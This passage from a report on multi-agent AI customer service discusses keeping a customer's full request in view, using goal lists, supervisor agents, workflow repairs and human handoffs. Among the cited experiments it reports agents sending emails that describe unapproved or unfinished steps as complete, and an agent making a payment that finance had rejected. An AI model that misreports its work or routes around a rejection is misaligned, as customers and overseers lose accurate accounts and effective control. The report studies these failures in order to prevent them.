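| Fastweb + Vodafone | LangChain, a supplier | Yes | Not reported |
| Airbnb | Its own staff | An orchestrator and a writing model | Context was lost in a handoff, with no count of lost goals |
| Nubank | Its own staff and a supplier | No | Not measured |
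| Best Buy | The company, the press and a supplier | Not stated | Not reported |
| Two voice-agent failures | McKinsey, a consultancy | Not stated | Agents misunderstood callers, with no counts |
| Rollback survey | Sinch, a supplier | Not stated | Not among the leading reasons |

The lack of a public example doesn't show that the failure is rare, because the evidence can be lost at several points. For example, once the system marks a case as solved, nobody has a reason to open the trace. The loosest rule for counting a case as solved in CoSupport AI's *Autonomous AI agents in customer support* requires only that the agent gave an answer.

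Customers also might not write again. In 89% of Nubank's live conversations about card deliveries, the customer wrote no more than 50 words, and in 37% the customer sent at most two messages. Only 22% of conversations with simulated customers were that short. Lyft's first simulated customers were also too patient and articulate, and its agents passed more than 90% of tests, but the results didn't reflect how they performed with real customers. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how often a customer will point out what an agent missed.

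When the customer does leave, the cancellation may come weeks later and through another channel. Suppose a company's agents ignore 1,000 cancellation threats in a year and, as in the earlier example, 40% of those customers leave. If one in ten of the 400 gives the ignored complaint as the reason, the company hears about 40 cases. If employees find the original chat for a quarter of those, they have traced 10 of the 1,000 ignored threats. The 600 customers who stay may never mention the threat again.

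Even those 10 traces would probably stay private, since they contain personal data and show the company making a mistake. The ProdAgent sessions and Airbnb's test data are not public. Suppliers also choose which customers to write about, and they are unlikely to choose a phone company that lost subscribers because its agents ignored their complaints. But companies can publish totals without releasing messages, as the ProdAgent study did. A phone company could report how many cancellation threats its agents received, how many they answered, and how many customers in each group had left three months later.

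## Ways to keep the whole request in view

The phone company can first guard against losing a customer's goal when the message arrives, by having the orchestrator keep a better record of what the customer wants. Later agents can hardly recover a goal that the orchestrator never wrote down.

### A list of open goals

The orchestrator can list everything the customer wants, name an agent responsible for each goal and state what must be true before that goal closes. The list then travels with the case, next to the customer's original message. For the double charge it might look like this:

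| Goal | Customer's words | Owner | Closes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess money back | "charged me $30 twice, for the third month. Refund it" | Billing specialist | The account shows a repayment for every duplicate charge in the three months |
| Correct billing from now on | "if you can't stop this" | Technical specialist | The specialist has removed the cause, and the next bill shows one charge |
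| An answer to the cancellation threat | "if you can't stop this I'm cancelling" | Orchestrator | The customer has an honest account of the cause, the repair and what happens next |

The third goal has to wait until the technical specialist reports back. If the specialist can't find the cause, the orchestrator must tell the customer, who may then ask to cancel. That request would be a new goal with its own row.

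An ordinary program should keep the list, so that an agent can't mark a goal as done just by saying so. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes such a record for agents that do mathematical research. The record lists each task's number, description, owner and status, and software outside the agents' conversation changes the status according to fixed rules. A phone company could add a rule that no case counts as solved while a goal is open. The chat with the customer could still end that day, while the case stayed open until the next bill.

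The closest test in customer service is *LedgerAgent* (2026), which gives an agent an explicit record of its task's state at every turn and checks company policy before the agent changes anything. On simulated customer-service tasks in four domains, the method made several models more consistent across repeated attempts. It targets agents that look up the right records but later act on stale or missing information, which is a different problem from forgetting a threat. The test combined the record with the policy check, so the improvement may not come from the record alone.

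A list like the one above takes a couple of hundred tokens, far less than a single order lookup in Anthropic's example. The greater danger is a mistake by whoever writes the list. If the orchestrator writes only "refund $30", every later agent will work from an incomplete list, and ticking every item may look like proof that the work is finished. Ma and colleagues suspected something similar when extra approval fields in their customer database failed to reduce false emails.

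Quoting the customer's words for each goal on the list makes some of these mistakes visible. A program can check that each quotation appears in the message, then show which parts of the message aren't quoted for any goal. If the list contained only "refund $30", the program would show the unquoted words "if you can't stop this I'm cancelling", and a model or an employee could decide whether they matter. This wouldn't find wishes that the customer only implied, so the service could also show the customer the list and ask whether anything is missing.

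*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) applies a related check to personal assistants. A model updates a record of what the user has confirmed, limited, revised or rejected, and anything the assistant proposed stays pending until the user accepts it. Before the assistant acts, its model compares the action with the record. It then retrieves six relevant exchanges from the original conversation to find out where the action's details came from. At the phone company, this could stop an agent from recording that the customer wanted a voucher when the agent had only offered one.

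Lists also go out of date. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) names two typical failures: an agent believes that a finished or cancelled task is still open, or it resumes a task after the reasons for it have changed. If the phone customer writes "forget the refund, just close my account", an agent with the old list might keep working on the refund. Each new message must therefore be able to change the list, and the old version should remain available in case the change was a mistake.

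### One agent responsible for the whole case

Even if every goal has a different owner, there may be nobody responsible for the whole case. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* describes the familiar result, in which a customer is passed along, repeats everything and realises that no one owns the problem.

The company can make one agent the owner of the case. Specialists return their results to the owner, and only the owner can ask the program to close the case. If the orchestrator calls specialists as tools, it is the natural owner because it still has the customer's message. If the billing specialist takes over the conversation instead, the design needs a rule that sends the case back to the owner after the refund.

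This should reduce displacement, because the agent that finished the refund no longer decides whether the customer has what they wanted. It should also help with handoffs that leave a duty to whoever comes next. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, those handoffs led to more forbidden actions than any other kind.

An AI agent stops running when the chat ends, so it can't wait for next month's bill as an employee could. The case record therefore has to list an owner, with a scheduled task attached to that entry. When the next bill is ready, the program restarts the owner with the message and the list, and the owner checks for a fourth double charge. Any capable model could do this, as long as the record lists it as the owner.

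The owner adds at least one model call per case, and more if every reply goes through it. The system can make fewer calls by letting the specialists talk to the customer and bringing in the owner only when one of them is about to close the case.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large field experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in which every chat that the AI system handled had a human owner. This designated worker supervised the chat and remained responsible for completing the service. Because every AI-handled chat had an owner, the experiment can't show how much difference ownership made. A person may also take responsibility more seriously than an agent does.

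Ownership also concentrates the risk. If the owner misreads the threat, no other agent has a duty to notice. If the company scores the owner on closed cases, the owner has the same reason to close early as the billing specialist had. Software that the owner can't override should therefore enforce the rule against closing a case with open goals.

### Extra checks for difficult requests

A company could use a second model call to check every action an agent proposes, but customers with simple questions would wait longer for no benefit. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) tests a way to reserve these checks for difficult requests. The tests used simulated customers of an online shop and an airline, with a single agent in each conversation.

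After each customer message, the agent's model first answers a separate question about whether the request is "simple" or "complex", using only one of those words. For the shop, a request is complex if it involves more than one thing or more than one order, contains a condition or a fallback, or could go wrong because one action blocks another. Once a conversation has been labeled complex, it keeps that label.

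In a complex conversation, the agent's instructions encourage it to ask about conflicting wishes before it acts. When the agent proposes a change to the company's records, the same model reviews the change, with more reasoning where the provider allows it. It checks whether the customer's other requests would still be possible, whether the details are right, and whether the change fits everything the customer said earlier. The agent can then make the change, correct it, drop it or ask the customer.

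One simulated customer wanted to return items from two orders and have each refund sent to the other order's payment method. If that wasn't possible, each refund could go back to its original payment method. The shop's policy allowed only this fallback. Without the extra checks, the agent treated the customer's first preference as the whole task and lost the fallback. With them, it kept the fallback until it had checked the policy, then used it. The checks lengthened the conversation from 22 to 39 seconds, but the customer sent five messages either way.

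Chen and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as passed if at least three runs succeeded. A model had classified 61 of the 114 shop tasks as containing conflicts of this kind, based on transcripts of the ordinary agent. The table shows the results for those 61 tasks and for the other 53, the latter calculated by subtraction.

| Customer model and agent model | 61 tasks with conflicts | Other 53 tasks |
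|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 37 passed, then 45 with checks | 30, then 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT 5.5 | 48, then 53 | 48, then 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 41, then 45 | 48, then 48 |

Results on the difficult tasks were better with the checks in all three setups. But with ChatGPT 5.5, the total number of tasks passed fell from 96 to 89, because the system passed 12 fewer of the easier tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that routine requests dilute or mask the benefit, but dilution wouldn't turn a gain into a loss. They describe the routing in detail only for the setup in the first row, where no easy task received the extra checks, so the cause of the drop with ChatGPT 5.5 remains unclear. On 50 airline tasks, the number passed rose by five with either agent model.

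In eight shop tasks that the checks turned from failures into successes, the average conversation lengthened from 36 to 74 seconds. Few customers would notice the delay if the router is selective, and in the first setup it sent only 29 of 456 runs to the slower path. But 40 of the 61 difficult tasks got no extra checks in any run, so some of that setup's improvement may be due to chance.

The phone customer's message meets the router's definition of complex, since it contains several requests and a condition. The check might still not catch that the threat was dropped, because it runs only before a change to the records. A $30 refund doesn't block anything the customer wants, so the check would probably approve it. The confirmation that follows changes no record, so it would go out unchecked. To catch the omission, the company would have to treat "close this case" as a change to the records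 too, and check it against the list of goals.

### A supervising agent during the run

Shen and colleagues use a separate supervisor agent to monitor the others as they work. At each handoff, the supervisor receives the overall goal, the earlier handoffs and the pending one. It can let the handoff pass, attach a note for the recipient, or return the work to the sender and explain what to change.

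Careful thought at every handoff would be slow, so the supervisor starts with a quick test. Its model has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether intervening here would strongly influence the final result. The system reads the probabilities that the model gives to the two words and calculates a priority:

v = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The company sets a threshold, τ. The higher v is above τ, the more likely the system is to start a full intervention, whose odds are

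[v / (1 − v)] / [τ / (1 − τ)]

With τ at 0.8, a priority of 0.9 gives odds of 9/4, or a 69% chance of intervention, and a priority of 0.5 gives a 20% chance. Raising τ makes interventions rarer without any retraining. The quick test took about 0.3 seconds. A full intervention, in which the model reasons at length and then writes its note or objection, took about 30 seconds.

To train the supervisor, Shen and colleagues stop a run partway through and continue it from that point twice with each of four different interventions and twice with none. Suppose the run scores 0.4 on average when left alone, and the four interventions lead to average scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average of all five scores is 0.48, so training makes the first two interventions more likely and the other two less likely. The quick test learns from the average size of the change, which is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.2)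 / 4 = 0.2. It learns to rank points where interventions change the score a lot above points where they change it little, whether the score rises or falls. Training does not change the agents under supervision.

In the multi-agent test, a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser answered factual questions. The score measures how closely the words of the answer match those of the correct answer.

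| Supervision | Average score | Turns the agents took per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.49 | 9.2 |
| Untrained supervisor, every handoff | 35.34 | 24.1 |
| Trained supervisor, every handoff | 47.83 | 11.9 |
| Untrained supervisor, about a quarter of turns | 41.44 | 13.5 |
| Trained supervisor, about a quarter of turns | 46.39 | 10.4 |

The trained supervisor raised the system's score by 5.34 points when it acted at every handoff, while the untrained one lowered it by 7.14 points and more than doubled the work. A supervisor can therefore drift like the over-strict verifier it is meant to correct. At the phone company, it might keep sending back an adequate reply because the wording could be warmer, while the customer waits. A cap on how often it can return the same work would limit the damage, though this system already had one.

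When it acted at every handoff, even the trained supervisor lowered scores on two of the three sets of simpler questions, by 3.5 and 2.8 points, though it raised them on all four sets that require combining facts. It intervened six times per question on average. At 30 seconds each, that would add about three minutes to a customer's chat if the interventions ran one after another. A service desk would have to intervene much less often, or supervise cases while the customer isn't waiting.

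The supervisor also needs the customer's whole message as its goal. If the phone company gives it only "refund $30", it will steer the agents towards the refund alone. Training is also harder than it is for search, where each question has a known answer to score against. The phone company would need simulated customers, and someone would have to write a complete list of goals for each one.

### Repairing the workflow

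Some losses recur because the workflow allows them, so the company can change the workflow instead of watching every run. Ma and colleagues had an agent repair each of their five simulated workplaces based on a failure their auditor had found. Another agent reviewed the changes and could send them back. The researchers then ran each repaired workplace 20 times.

| Workplace | What the repair added | Runs with the targeted failure |
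|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The payment software adds up everything the customer has received that quarter before it pays | 0 of 20 |
| Outage review | A separate checker must find enough evidence for a cause before an agent can record it | 0 of 20 |
| Confidential records | Every request to the specialist must include who is asking and what they may see | 0 of 20 |
| Contract review | Nobody can sign without evidence of a legal review of that contract | 0 of 20 |
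| Discount emails | The sales agent checks more strictly that its email doesn't describe unfinished steps as complete | 3 of 20 |

Three failures in 100 runs is a good result, but every run used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even where 20 runs produced no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%. As a rough comparison, the same model broke the compensation cap in two of six runs before the repair, and at that rate 20 clean runs in a row would be very unlikely.

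The evidence for the handoff repair is much weaker. Three of 20 runs (15%) still failed, all because an email misstated the decision on the discount, which is the failure most like a lost cancellation threat. A closely related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had made this kind of mistake in 2 of 15 runs (13%) without any repair. The reviewing agent had approved the change at the first attempt, so its approval could not replace running the system again.

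In those three runs, a stale summary overwrote a genuine approval, or an earlier record made an unapproved discount look further along than it was. The sales agent had no single, current record of the decision to check against. An earlier experiment shows that consulting the approver isn't enough either. When a rule required it, agents did so in 29 of 30 runs, but 7 runs still ended with a false email because agents didn't always reconcile the approver's reply with what they had already written. These results support giving the phone company's agents one list of goals that they must all read and update, instead of separate notes in billing, technical support and retention.

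A phone company could protect that list in a handoff by adapting the repair for confidential records. The workplace's software has a record of who is asking and what that person may see, and it rejects any request that doesn't carry this information in the required form. The phone company could similarly reject any handoff that doesn't include both the customer's message and the open goals. It would then need to restore damaged handoffs, as Sun and colleagues did, less often.

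Strict checks can also stop useful work. In one repaired run, an assistant made three requests without the required fields, and the software rejected them all. The assistant then used a public directory to tell the employee that the budget allocation was pending, and advised them to confirm it. This protected the confidential figures, but the employee learned less than the specialist could have told them. In the contract workplace, the agents referred the contract to someone else in all 20 runs. This was correct because every contract had a defect, but it doesn't show that the repaired system would sign a sound one.

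Agents may also reach the same result by another route. After the compensation repair, finance sometimes rejected a payment that an agent in another role then made under its own authority. The total stayed within the cap, but the rejection had no effect. Finding such cases requires a new audit of the repaired workplaces, because a test that checks only for the old failure will pass.

### Training agents on a shared outcome

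The company could instead reward each agent during training when the customer's whole goal is met, not when the agent completes its own part. The billing specialist would then have a reason to mention the recurring fault to a colleague, and the orchestrator would have a reason to list the threat.

When agents share a reward, it is hard to tell which of them earned it. Suppose four agents handle the double charge, each does its part correctly 80% of the time, and each receives 1 point if the customer's three goals are met and 0 otherwise. When the billing specialist does its part correctly, the other three also do so only 51% of the time (0.8³), so the specialist gets nothing for good work in the other 49% of cases. Training can average this out over many runs, but more agents require more runs.

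One solution is to compare what happened with what would have happened if a single agent had acted differently. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) train a model to estimate this difference and use it as the agent's reward. They tested the method on teams of units in a computer game. Shen and colleagues make a similar comparison when training their supervisor, but they run the alternatives instead of estimating them, which takes ten partial runs for each point examined. The phone company can't replay a real customer's conversation ten times, so it would again depend on simulated customers.

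Shen and colleagues trained the supervisor but not the working agents, partly because long runs make the working agents expensive to train, and partly because training can make them too specialised in their training environment. For example, if the simulated customers always complain when an answer is missing, the agents may learn to wait for the complaint, but many real customers leave without complaining. Shen and colleagues didn't compare their supervisor with agents trained on a shared reward, so their results don't show which would work better.

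A shared reward is also only as good as its definition. Rewarding the whole team for the status "solved", or for keeping the customer, would cause the same problems as rewarding a single specialist that way. A reward based on the next bill would be closer to what the phone customer wants, but it would arrive a month late.

### Transfer to a person

Some cases need an employee because no agent has the necessary tools or because the customer has lost patience with agents. The company has to decide in advance when to transfer a case.

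Alibaba's experiment gives the best evidence on when to transfer a chat from an AI to a human. In August 2024, 302 of 647 customer-service workers supervised an AI system that handled standard requests, while still answering other customers themselves. The other workers handled all their chats without it. Monitoring software transferred a chat to a worker when the issue was beyond the AI's abilities or the customer showed frustration, and workers could also step in whenever they thought they should.

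The AI system shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back about the same issue, but customers rated the chats it was allowed to handle substantially lower. When the system transferred a chat for technical reasons, workers preserved the quality of the service. They were less successful when it transferred a frustrated customer, writing fewer messages, asking for less information and offering solutions less actively. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to timing, since the system often reacted only after the frustration had built up. Workers who stepped in earlier on their own initiative kept up more of their effort.

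For the phone customer, signs of anger would therefore be a poor trigger for a transfer, because the opening message already contains better ones. The company could transfer a case to a person when the customer threatens to leave unless a fault is repaired, when the same fault returns after a refund, when no available agent can meet one of the goals, when a check has rejected an agent's work twice, or when the customer asks for a person.

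More transfers mean more work for employees, but the cost can be small compared with the loss of a customer. Suppose an employee costs $1 a minute and spends ten minutes on a customer worth $600 in future profit. The transfer pays for itself if it lowers the chance that the customer leaves by more than 1.7 percentage points. This assumes an employee is free. If the customer has to wait half an hour, the transfer may make them more likely to leave.

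The employee also needs a usable record. TechTarget recommends passing on the transcript, the account history, the actions already taken, the reason for the transfer, suggested next steps and any warnings about risk or policy. This advice comes from a trade publication and the format is untested, but it covers more than a transcript and a summary. For the phone customer, the first lines could read: "This is the customer's third double charge in three months. We have now repaid all $90. We haven't found the cause, because the technical agent can't open the payment system. The customer will cancel unless the double charges stop. Please find the cause and reply today." The list of open goals and the original message would follow, so the employee can check whether those lines left anything out.

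Employees can drop a goal too, particularly if their own targets discourage the work. Alibaba paid its workers by the number of chats and adjusted the pay for quality, but it mentions only volume when describing pay for the chats open to the AI system. If the quality adjustment didn't apply to those chats, workers had less reason to spend time on them after a takeover. That wouldn't explain why they did better with technical problems than with frustrated customers, since the pay was the same for both. But a phone company that wants its employees to answer cancellation threats should make sure they don't lose money by doing it properly.
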